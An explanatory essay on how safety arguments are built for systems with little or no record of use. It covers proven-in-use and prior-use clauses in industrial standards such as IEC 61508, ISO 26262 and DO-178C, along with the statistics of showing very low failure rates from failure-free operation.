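# How safety arguments for new systems fail when there is no record of use

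## What is a safety argument, and what does a record of use add to it?

A safety argument is any reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers make such arguments for nuclear reactors, aircraft, railway signals and medical pumps, usually because a regulator or a customer will not let the system run without one. When equipment has been in service for years, part of the argument can simply be that many copies have run for a long time and little has gone wrong. The documented history that supports this statement, including any failures, is the equipment's record of use.

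Because a new technology has no record of use, its makers have to base their safety arguments on tests, analysis of the design, similarity to something older, or a cautious start on a small scale. Some of these arguments have failed badly. The developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face the same difficulty. Some of them have adopted the safety case, a structured safety argument presented with its evidence, from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the surge of interest to 2024 and count Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers whose safety frameworks now include safety cases.

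### The parts of a safety case

A boiler can have a temperature sensor that closes the fuel valve when the water gets too hot, putting out the burner. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, which here is an overheated boiler with the burner still lit. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a boiler under a school carries more risk than one in an empty shed that is equally likely to burst.

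The claim might be that the sensor will shut off the burner in time, with an acceptably low rate of failure. The evidence might include bench measurements against a reference thermometer, a calculation of how fast the water heats up, and the history of the same sensor in other boilers. To turn this evidence into a case, someone must explain why a sensor that is accurate on the bench will also be accurate inside the boiler. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces the definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's own standard, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The last phrase means that a safety case for a boiler in a school basement does not cover the same boiler on a ship.

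A safety case cannot prove that a system is safe, because nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size or foresee everything that will happen around it. Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if true. For example, scale might build up on the probe and make it read low, or a single power cut might disable both the sensor and the valve. A good case has an answer to each defeater, and its owners revise it when the system changes. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers in the older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is scrapped.

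### Where safety cases came from

The safety case started in British nuclear licensing. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires every nuclear plant to have a licence before it operates, and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes an adequate safety case as one of the standard licence conditions. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and an accident at Seveso in Italy caused an environmental disaster two years later. From 1984, British regulations required manufacturers at hazardous sites to write their own safety reports.

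The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the inquiry and made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor recall in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018) that the first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The government put Cullen's main proposals into law in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, reviewed the early effects of these regulations in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

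These regimes all require whoever creates a risk to show how they control it, and a competent regulator then challenges their case. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, thought the main benefit came from preparing the case and much less from the document itself. One operator, for example, had modified a 1970s platform to take an extra pipeline. While writing its safety case, it realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million fixing this.

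### Worn parts and design errors

The boiler's sensor can fail because something in it wears out, such as a joint that cracks or a contact that corrodes. In IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, this is a random hardware failure. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, paraphrases the standard's definition as "your kit breaks". Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will break, but thousands of them will break at a fairly steady rate, which a manufacturer can estimate with reasonable accuracy.

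Now suppose that the sensor's software stores the temperature in a single byte, which can hold no number above 255. At 256 degrees the reading wraps round to zero and the burner stays lit. No part has worn out, and replacing the sensor with a new one of the same model won't help, because every copy has the same error. This is a systematic fault, meaning a fault of design or specification that is present in every copy and causes failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Only a change to the design, or to how people make or operate the product, will remove such a fault. Anyone could reproduce the failure by heating the sensor to 256 degrees, but someone first has to think of trying it. For that reason, the standard's notes treat the rate of such failures as impossible to predict accurately with statistics.

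Errors of this kind are common among the incidents that investigators have examined. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them and faults in design and implementation in another 15%. So in roughly three out of five incidents, the fault was present before the system was switched on. Changes after commissioning caused a further 20%. The sample is small and contains only systems that went wrong, so it gives no failure rate for control systems in general. The analysis also dates from 1995, although HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept it unchanged on the grounds that the lessons still held.

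A record of use is attractive because it can provide evidence about design errors that nobody has found. Engineers can list the ways a wire breaks, but they can't list all the errors in a design, because they know only the ones already found. Service exposes a system to conditions that no one thought to test. Ten thousand boilers in different basements, for example, will encounter hard water, bad wiring and caretakers who prop things open. If some combination of these triggers a fault, there is a fair chance that somebody will notice. A long record without such failures is evidence that any remaining errors are rarely triggered. Some standards classify a component as "proven in use" if its record meets set conditions.

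### Which conditions did the record cover?

How much such evidence can show depends on the operational profile, which is the mix and frequency of conditions that a system meets in real use. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, illustrates this with an invented supplier of rugged temperature sensors. The supplier has 100 sensors in the field, all running the same version of the software. Together they have run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The air around them is normally about 100°C, but occasionally something goes wrong and the temperature climbs as high as 500°C for some hours. The operators then shut the plant down, inspect the sensor and start up again.

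A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification allows this, so the assessor accepts the old record as relevant. The supplier has also replaced a supporting chip that is no longer made, and has carefully checked that the new chip carries out every instruction exactly as the old one did. But the new chips are somewhat more sensitive to their surroundings and raise error signals more often, sometimes four at once. The software's log has room for two of these groups of four. The third makes the log overflow, and the software crashes.

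In the old plants it never came to that, because every hot spell ended in a shutdown and the restart reset the software. In the new plant the sensor fails dangerously about once a fortnight. The job calls for safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the least demanding of the four grades in IEC 61508, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 operating hours, or one in a little over ten years. (SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.)

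Ladkin made the story up, so it doesn't show how often records mislead, but the mechanism is realistic. All 100 sensors had the undersized log the whole time. The half a million hours were good evidence, but only about sensors that are restarted after every hot spell. The specification didn't help anyone spot this limit, because it listed the conditions the sensor should survive but not how often, or in what order, they would occur.

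### Three kinds of novelty

Ladkin's supplier had moved a known product into a new setting and also changed it. Both count as novelty, as does the more obvious case of a technology that nobody has used before. Cant and Mahony (2011), in *Urgent Operational Requirements*, make the same distinctions for military equipment bought in a hurry: systems acquired from scratch, systems modified during their service life, and systems put to uses nobody originally intended.

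For the boiler, a new technology might be a camera that estimates the water temperature from the look of the flame, which has no record at all. A known technology in a new setting would be the old sensor in a ship's engine room. The engineer can still learn from the record how the sensor ages, but the record covers the wrong operational profile, one without salt air or rolling. A known system that has been changed would be the old sensor, in the old basement, with new software. The operational profile is familiar, but the record comes from the sensor running its earlier software.

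Equipment certifiers are strict about what counts as proven. *Qualification of New Technology* (2011), a guide from DNV GL, which certifies ships and offshore equipment, treats proven technology as new when it is used in a new environment. Even a set of proven components may count as new if they are assembled in a novel way. The American Bureau of Shipping's *New Technology Qualification* (2018) sorts technology into four categories by the novelty of its design and application. The least novel is an existing design that pushes the limits of present applications, so there is no sharp line at which a setting becomes new.

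NASA rates the maturity of its technologies on a scale of readiness levels up to 9, which is for systems proven in flight. Under NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, a "heritage" system initially drops to level 5 when it is used in a different architecture and a different environment. If analysis then shows that the old and new conditions are close enough, it may return to 6 or 7, but the old flights are not enough to restore it to 9. NASA does this because projects that treat adapted heritage systems as finished tend to skimp on development steps that the adaptation needs.

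A change to a system can quickly make its record of use out of date, as a recent case from aviation shows. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose pitched without warning. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the investigators' record on NTSB Reports (2025). Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European regulator, EASA (2026), says a software update had made an onboard computer susceptible to this problem. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* gives a count of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft.

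Radiation can randomly flip a bit in a computer's memory, which is an old problem for avionics designers. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that the usual defence is to have several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one that went wrong. Daniels, who has written flight software, suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check. This is a guess, and the official investigation was still open in May 2026. If it is right, every aircraft with the update had the same weakness, even though the particle strike was random. The remedy was to return those aircraft to the previous version of the software, which had a record of use.

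### Two ways for a safety argument to fail

When people call a safety argument a failure, they may mean that the system hurt someone or that the argument did not support its conclusion, and either can happen without the other.

An accident can happen even when the safety argument is sound. One hundred boiler sensors running all year accumulate 876,000 hours of operation. At the highest failure rate that SIL 1 permits, they would have nearly nine dangerous failures in that year. If one of those failures happened while a boiler was overheating, the boiler could burst. The safety case would still be correct, because its conclusion was only that the failure rate would be low.

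The opposite combination is harder to see because nothing draws attention to it. Later in Ladkin's story, a rival supplier wins a contract at a stricter grade with less operating history and less logging, and an assessor approves its sensor in full conformity with the standard. The sensor may work for decades, but the record gave nobody good reason to expect that. Wilkinson reports the same mismatch from real inspections, which found well-run installations with poor safety cases and poor installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. Critics call safety cases of the second kind "paper safety". The two best-known examples, in which the argument was bad and people died, are the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners with the flight-control function MCAS.

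The Boeing 787 is an example without casualties. It had carried passengers since 2011 when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a precaution for every aircraft of the type, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2015). Each 787 has four main control units for its engine-driven generators. A software counter inside each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. (This figure is consistent with a counter that increases every hundredth of a second and has a maximum of 2,147,483,647.) If the crew had powered up all four units at the same time, all four would shut down at the same time, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power.

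Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Any argument that treated the four units as independent protection against a loss of power was therefore wrong from the first flight. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, and the FAA's order mentions no aircraft that had lost power in the air. Service experience might never have exposed the fault, because an airline that switched its aircraft off every few months could have added trouble-free hours indefinitely without reaching day 248. The FAA required a full power-down at least every 120 days until Boeing had new software ready.

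## When do industrial standards accept past use as evidence?

Standards that accept past use as evidence put conditions on the record, because years of trouble-free use can leave a fault undiscovered. An airline could have flown 787s for years without trouble and learned nothing about what happens after 248 days of continuous power. Nearly all of these standards cover the same four points: whether the units in the record are the same version as the one now on offer, whether they were used in a similar setting, whether failures would have been noticed and recorded, and whether the design changed during the recorded hours. The standards differ in how close a match they require and in how much other work a good record can replace.

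### IEC 61508

The basic conditions are in clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which covers hardware and complete systems. The compliance vendor Cristal Standards (2026) lists them as a documented and stable operating history, an environment that matches the intended one, no significant design changes during the period, and a practice of recording, classifying and investigating field failures. According to the equipment maker Omron, a claim based on past use also needs analysis and testing if the old and new conditions of use differ in any way.

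An ordinary maintenance log may well not meet these requirements, which the *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) from the 61508 Association, an industry group, calls "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs recorded hours in service, firmware revision records, evidence about the manufacturer's quality management, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. For example, a school boiler sensor that reads too high shuts off the burner unnecessarily and leaves the school cold, which is a safe failure, while reading too low is a dangerous one. If the caretaker writes only "replaced sensor" in the logbook, nobody can tell later which kind of failure it was.

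Even a perfect record of past use replaces only part of the safety argument, mainly the evidence that the developers followed the prescribed methods for avoiding systematic faults. Omron points out that designers must still respect the standard's limits on hardware architecture, calculate the rate of dangerous random failures, and make the system respond properly when it detects a fault.

Part 3 of the standard covers software and offers three ways to justify an existing program. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, describes them. Under Route 1S, the supplier shows that the developers followed the standard from the start. Under Route 2S, the supplier shows that the program is proven in use. Route 3S is for a program whose developers followed some other process, which an assessor examines.

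Route 2S has no conditions of its own and refers back to the clause in Part 2, so the assessor treats the program as if it were hardware. The guide therefore adds practical requirements. The supplier needs an auditable count of the copies running, and bulk sales of untraceable licences don't count because there is no evidence that anyone installed them. The fault database must come with an estimate of how many faults users never reported. The new operational profile must be similar to the old one. A supplier may pool the hours of several releases only with a quantitative justification for treating them as one.

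### IEC TS 61508-3-1

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), technical specification TS 61508-3-1, acknowledges that Route 2S fits poorly in the standard. The route is in Part 3, which covers only software, but its conditions come from a clause in Part 2, which excludes software. The specification provides a replacement, but only for SIL 1 or SIL 2 functions.

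The supplier must have a description of the program that meets the standard's rules for a software requirements specification and covers the program's previous use. According to a catalogue summary from IEC (2016), the earlier hardware, configuration, interfaces and compiler settings should closely match the new ones. (A compiler turns the programmer's text into machine instructions, and its settings can change those instructions.) The supplier must analyse and document any deviation, and have evidence that failures would have been detected.

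The specification also calls for a record of which combinations of inputs and outputs occurred, and with what timing. This improves on counting hours, because it would have exposed the gap in the record of Ladkin's temperature sensor, which had never been through two hot spells without a restart. But the notes to the specification describe two difficulties. Hidden internal states can make a program behave differently on the same combination of inputs, and the demonstration may be hard when the inputs include a clock signal or are analogue, as a temperature sensor's main input is.

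### IEC 61511

Refineries, chemical plants and other process industries have their own standard, IEC 61511, and its corresponding term is "prior use". EEMUA's *Prior use* explains that a plant may use existing devices if it has enough verifiable operating experience and data from "very similar applications". The plant then does not have to show that the manufacturer used the IEC 61508 methods for avoiding systematic faults.

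The 61508 Association gives the same minimum list of evidence for prior use as for proven in use, including the firmware revisions. It also stresses that the plant's operator keeps overall responsibility even after handing the assessment to a supplier. This makes some sense, because an operator that has maintained the same pressure transmitters for years may know their operating environment and failures better than their manufacturer does. The clause is not new, since the complete set of parts in IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

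### ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, treats a proven in use argument as an exception. Under clause 14 of Part 8, a carmaker can use one to bypass the standard's entire development process for a component, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). The component may come from another vehicle model, another safety-related industry, or an off-the-shelf product not designed for cars.

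In return, the carmaker must show a very low rate of incidents, at most one in a billion hours for the most demanding of the standard's four grades. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adds that the processor chip and the binary (the file of machine instructions) must be the same as before, so a program rebuilt after even a trivial change counts as a different program.

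The accuracy of an incident rate depends on the reports behind it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that missing detail in operating data limits the reliability claims an assessor can justify, and that assessors often have to work with incomplete data. For example, a fleet's log might include every collision but leave out the times the software misread a road sign and nothing happened.

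### DO-178C

In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C allows an applicant to seek some certification credit for a program's "product service history". The applicant has to show that the history gives a level of safety equivalent to the usual development evidence. Whether the authority accepts it depends on how well the developers controlled versions, how effectively users reported problems, how relevant the old environment is to the new one, and what effect any modifications had. The length of the history and the actual error rate also count. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* notes that DO-254, the corresponding standard for airborne electronic hardware, has a similar idea called relevant service experience.

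### The nuclear regulators' common position

The strictest conditions are in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers in nine countries. The task force holds that operating experience alone never justifies a safety system. A plant may count past use as equivalent to a factory or site test, but not as evidence that the design is good.

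To get even this credit, the plant must show that the functions, input ranges and data rates are the same as in the earlier installations, and that the version and configuration are consistent. That consistency can be hard to establish, because a supplier may replace the simple electronics in a sensor with a microprocessor without its customers knowing. One such sensor contained 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for communicating over the plant's network. If earlier users never connected it to a network, their experience covers only the sensing code.

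The task force also wants evidence that the data include every safety-significant fault. Where the difference matters, the data should distinguish operation at full power from shutdown. The task force warns that even old protection systems may have little relevant operating experience, because they are on standby most of the time. Similarly, the boiler sensor may have run for ten years without the water ever getting too hot.

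The conditions compare as follows.

| Standard | Same version | Similar setting | Failure reporting | Changes during the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 Part 2, clause 7.4.10 | Stable history, with firmware revisions | Match with the intended use; analysis and tests for any difference | Classified and investigated, with dangerous failures separate | No significant design change |
| IEC 61508 Part 3, Route 2S | Full release history | Similar operational profile | Fault database, with an estimate of under-reporting | Pooling of releases only with a quantitative justification |
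| IEC TS 61508-3-1 | Description of the program and its previous use | Close match of hardware, compiler settings, configuration and interfaces | Evidence of failure detection | Analysis of every deviation |
| IEC 61511, prior use | Firmware revisions | Very similar applications | Verifiable data, with dangerous failures separate | Evidence of the manufacturer's configuration management |
| ISO 26262 Part 8, clause 14 | Identical binary and chip | Field use, possibly in another industry | Incident rate below the limit for the grade | Any new binary is a different component |
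| DO-178C, service history | Controlled versions | Relevant environment | Effective problem reporting | Assessment of modifications |
| Nuclear common position | Consistent version and configuration | Same functions, input ranges and data rates | Evidence that no safety-significant fault is missing | Assessment of maintenance and upgrades |

### Can software be proven in use at all?

Some specialists think hours of operation are the wrong measure for software. Software does not wear out with use, and running a boiler at 80 degrees, for however long, will never reveal a sensor fault that appears only at 256 degrees. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes wide agreement that software quality depends above all on how people develop the software, and that testing it afterwards is not enough.

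*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) defends counting hours of operation as evidence. Schäbe worked for the certifier TÜV Rheinland and Braband for Siemens. They accept that a program is deterministic but argue that its surroundings are not. A small fraction of the input sequences a sensor could receive lead to a wrong output. As the boiler heats up, cools down and loses power from time to time, the sensor occasionally receives one of those sequences. The failures therefore seem random to an observer, even though each has a definite cause.

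The mathematics supports them under certain conditions. Suppose that on average the first fault causes a failure once every *a*₁ hours, the second once every *a*₂ hours, and so on. If there are many faults, and each causes failures rarely and independently of the others, then the failures together come close to a Poisson process. That means they occur at random with a constant average rate, which is the sum of the separate rates:

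λ = 1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + …

Suppose three faults cause failures once in 200,000, 300,000 and 600,000 hours. Together they cause one failure in 100,000 hours, which is at the limit for SIL 1. An engineer could estimate this combined rate from the record without knowing what any of the faults are.

The theorem needs the triggers to be random, the environment to stay the same, and the system to restart after each failure. Some of the most worrying faults break these assumptions. Failures of the 787's generator counters, for example, would be neither random nor independent. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, is a less obvious example. One of its faults needed an unusual series of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators could type that fast only after some practice. The failure rate could therefore rise as staff became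 more skilled, even though the software and the hospital stayed the same. Schäbe and Braband use this machine as an example of failures that look random, but they acknowledge that its failure rate may have changed over time.

Ladkin would accept hours of past use as evidence, but he thought the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 accepted the wrong ones. It asks only for "sufficiently similar" use, which let the assessor in his story accept the old record. Ladkin wanted two stricter conditions. The inputs must have the same statistical distribution as before, including how often the extremes occur, and the supplier must be certain to detect every failure. His imaginary sensor fails the second condition because the part that crashes is the log, which would have had to record its own crash.

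These ideas went into a formal proposal. At an April 2013 meeting of the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, the chair asked the German members to draft new conditions for assessing software as "proven in use". They finished the draft that July. Ladkin (2013) explained in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* that it was meant to state when past failures justify a prediction about future ones. The statistician Bev Littlewood had advised the group for four years. The draft was intended to become a technical specification, and IEC published TS 61508-3-1 in 2016.

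Schäbe and Braband thought that recent work by Ladkin and Littlewood led to "very restrictive requirements". They wanted minimum conditions that would make engineers' work easier, with assessors checking that each record met them. Their minimum still requires a representative environment, a supplier able to observe and record every failure, and records showing when each unit was in and out of service. They also concede that fixing a bug in a component usually makes it a different component. Both sides would reject a bare total of operating hours, and they disagree mainly about whether the old and new settings must be identical or only similar.

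Loebl (2013), replying under the same title and drawing mostly on other writers, pointed out that reliable software can still be unsafe, a problem that better statistics cannot solve. From 2008 to 2010, Loebl had worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a company's claim that its software was fit for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. If "failure" means a departure from the specification, a program that correctly implements a bad specification has a perfect record. This is not a minor exception, because inadequate specification was the most common primary cause in HSE's analysis of incidents.

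These arguments support a limited use of the record. Hours of use can be evidence about software, so the blanket objection is too strong. But they are evidence only about the specified behaviour of one version in one pattern of use. The nuclear regulators' rule, which gives a good record the same weight as a long test, fits these limits better than a rule that lets the record replace the whole development process.

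### The third edition

IEC has not yet published the third edition of IEC 61508, so the 2010 conditions still apply. IEC's listing for the new Part 3, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 and that the document is still in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

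For software, the new edition moves the conditions of TS 61508-3-1 into the standard itself. That 2016 specification applied only up to SIL 2. The new edition extends the conditions to the two highest grades of systematic capability, a scale from 1 to 4 for how well a component avoids systematic faults, so more software can rely on past use.

Part 7 contains an annex on the statistics of proven in use, which Schäbe and Braband called controversial in 2015. IEC has revised the annex with new wording, explanations and examples. IEC's list of significant changes to Part 2 does not include the proven-in-use clause, so the conditions for hardware will probably stay much as they are.

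### Systems that are new or change often

None of these clauses helps a system that nobody has used. Under IEC 61508, its makers have to follow the standard from the start or have an assessor examine what they did instead. They may still claim credit for old components, but only if the new system uses them as the old one did. The developers of the European rocket Ariane 5 reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 and reduced testing because of the unit's record. Schäbe and Braband recount how the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed both the main unit and its backup on the first flight in 1996.

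Frequent software updates cause a different problem. If a manufacturer with 100 boiler sensors in service updates their software every month, each version collects about 73,000 hours of use, well short of the 300,000 failure-free hours that Ladkin gives for a SIL 1 claim. With 1,000 sensors, each version would collect 730,000 hours, which is more than enough, but no sensor would have run the same version for longer than a month. The record could not reveal a fault like the 787's, which takes eight months to appear, and it would lack the year or more of history that *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* describes as an IEC 61508 requirement. That paper also notes that requiring identical software can stop developers from rapidly improving a machine-learning component by retraining it.

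The 61508 Association's guide for assessors allows a supplier to treat an old release with a long record as a baseline, have an assessor use Route 3S to examine the changes made since then, and follow the full standard for all later changes. The record then supports only the baseline, so the safety case for the current version also depends on the analysis of every change.

Fixing a known fault can therefore improve a product but weaken the evidence for it. In Ladkin's story, the supplier fixes the undersized log and releases version 1.5, but the half a million hours of use were recorded on version 1.4, which has failed. The supplier has to justify the new version by analysing its code. It will have half a million hours of use for version 1.5 only after another 100 sensors have run for up to a year.

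## How much failure-free use is enough?

Ladkin calculates that the half-million failure-free hours in his story are enough for a SIL 1 claim. For SIL 4, the supplier would need 600 times as many. Both figures come from a formula that assumes that the failure rate is constant and that somebody notices every failure.

### The basic formula

If a boiler sensor fails dangerously *r* times per hour on average, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without such a failure is

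e^(−*rt*)

At the SIL 1 limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, this chance is 37% after 100,000 hours. A clean record of that length is weak evidence, because a sensor right at the limit would produce one more than a third of the time. After 300,000 hours the chance is down to 5%, and for any worse sensor it is lower still. Statisticians then say they have 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. To find the hours needed for any confidence *C*, set the chance equal to 1 − *C* and solve for *t*:

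*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

The numerator is about 3.0 for 95% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 1.2 for 70%. The hours can come from many units at once, so the last column below shows how long 100 units running continuously would take.

| Claim | Highest acceptable rate | Confidence | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 95% | 300,000 | 4 months |
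| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 95% | 300 million | 340 years |
| ISO 26262, top grade | 1 in a billion hours | 70% | 1.2 billion | 1,400 years |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 in a billion flight hours | 95% | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The carmakers' standard sets a very strict limit on the failure rate but requires only modest confidence that a component meets it. A component with a failure rate right at the limit would still pass 30% of the time. At 95% confidence, the component would need as many failure-free hours as the airliner.

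Published figures for the SILs can differ from these by a factor of ten. Each SIL covers a band of failure rates, and the table uses the upper end, as Ladkin does. (The hours he lists for 90% and 95% confidence are those the formula gives for 95% and 99%.) Analog Devices shows that the table in IEC 61508 uses the lower end, so SIL 2 requires 30 million hours instead of 3 million. One possible justification is that a sensor is only part of a safety function and should account for only a tenth of the permitted failures. If the lower end is used, SIL 1 requires 3 million hours, and Ladkin's supplier falls well short.

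A single failure need not rule out a SIL 1 claim at 95% confidence, but it raises the operating time required from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Some engineers reject this calculation when the failure comes from a design fault. They would fix the fault and start the count again from zero.

For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a shutdown valve, the formula uses demands instead of hours. About 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the valve fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

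### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The airliner figure comes from a rule that catastrophic failures should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system which just meets the figure has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is not excessive, because an aircraft has many such systems. But that fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in its life, a thirtieth of the 3 billion in the table, so even a perfect record over that whole life would not confirm the figure.

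Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a "prior" (a statement of how probable each possible failure rate is) and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose the assessor has no idea of the rate and treats all values as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

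If an assessor knows nothing about a system beforehand, 1,000 hours without failure gives it an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of reaching a million. They conceded that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a clean test of 1,000 hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the assessor would have had to put that chance at 46% before the test, which then raised it by four percentage points.

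Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testing would take to produce one failure. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, the expected wait is over a million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Littlewood and Strigini then examine two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years, because frequent bugs show up early and the ones that remain are rare. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault.

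The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

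Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and a test of that input takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. This might help with an emergency shutdown system, but not with a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

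According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If tests cannot give enough confidence, the rest has to come from what the assessor knew before testing, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the results. Nobody has good grounds for such detailed probabilities, so people tend to pick a mathematically convenient distribution, and the result may depend on that choice.

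In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the developers met a particular goal. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method searches all of them for the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion given the evidence.

Self-driving cars show how this works. Suppose the requirement, *b*, is to match the average US driver, at slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. The developers aimed for a rate, *g*, that is 100 times lower, and the assessor's confidence that they succeeded is *θ* = 90%. The worst-case prior puts that whole 90% exactly at *g*, because a clean record would count for more if the cars were better still. It puts the other 10% just above *b*, because cars that only just miss the requirement are the hardest to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the cars meet the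 requirement are then at least

*θ* / (1 − *θ*) × e^(*n*(*b* − *g*))

Raising confidence from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 95% (19 to 1) takes about 69 million failure-free miles, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). The basic formula, which doesn't use prior beliefs, requires 275 million miles for 95% confidence.

The reduction of some 200 million miles depends entirely on the assessor's 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to such cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) and concluded that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. The method does remove the optimism that an arbitrary curve can introduce.

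The result is also not conservative in every respect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst-case prior depends on the question, so a claim about the failure rate has a different worst-case prior from a claim about the next 1,000 demands. Whether the result is conservative also depends on the statistical model and on how detailed the records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reports that even a cautious use of the data can be dangerously optimistic if a car's log records that its safety monitor failed but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake.

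### What if the tests are not independent?

All the calculations so far assume that a failure in one hour, mile or demand is independent of failures in the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens if an assessor doubts this. Their model adds the probability that one failure immediately follows another. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, failures cluster, as they might when a car drives through bad weather.

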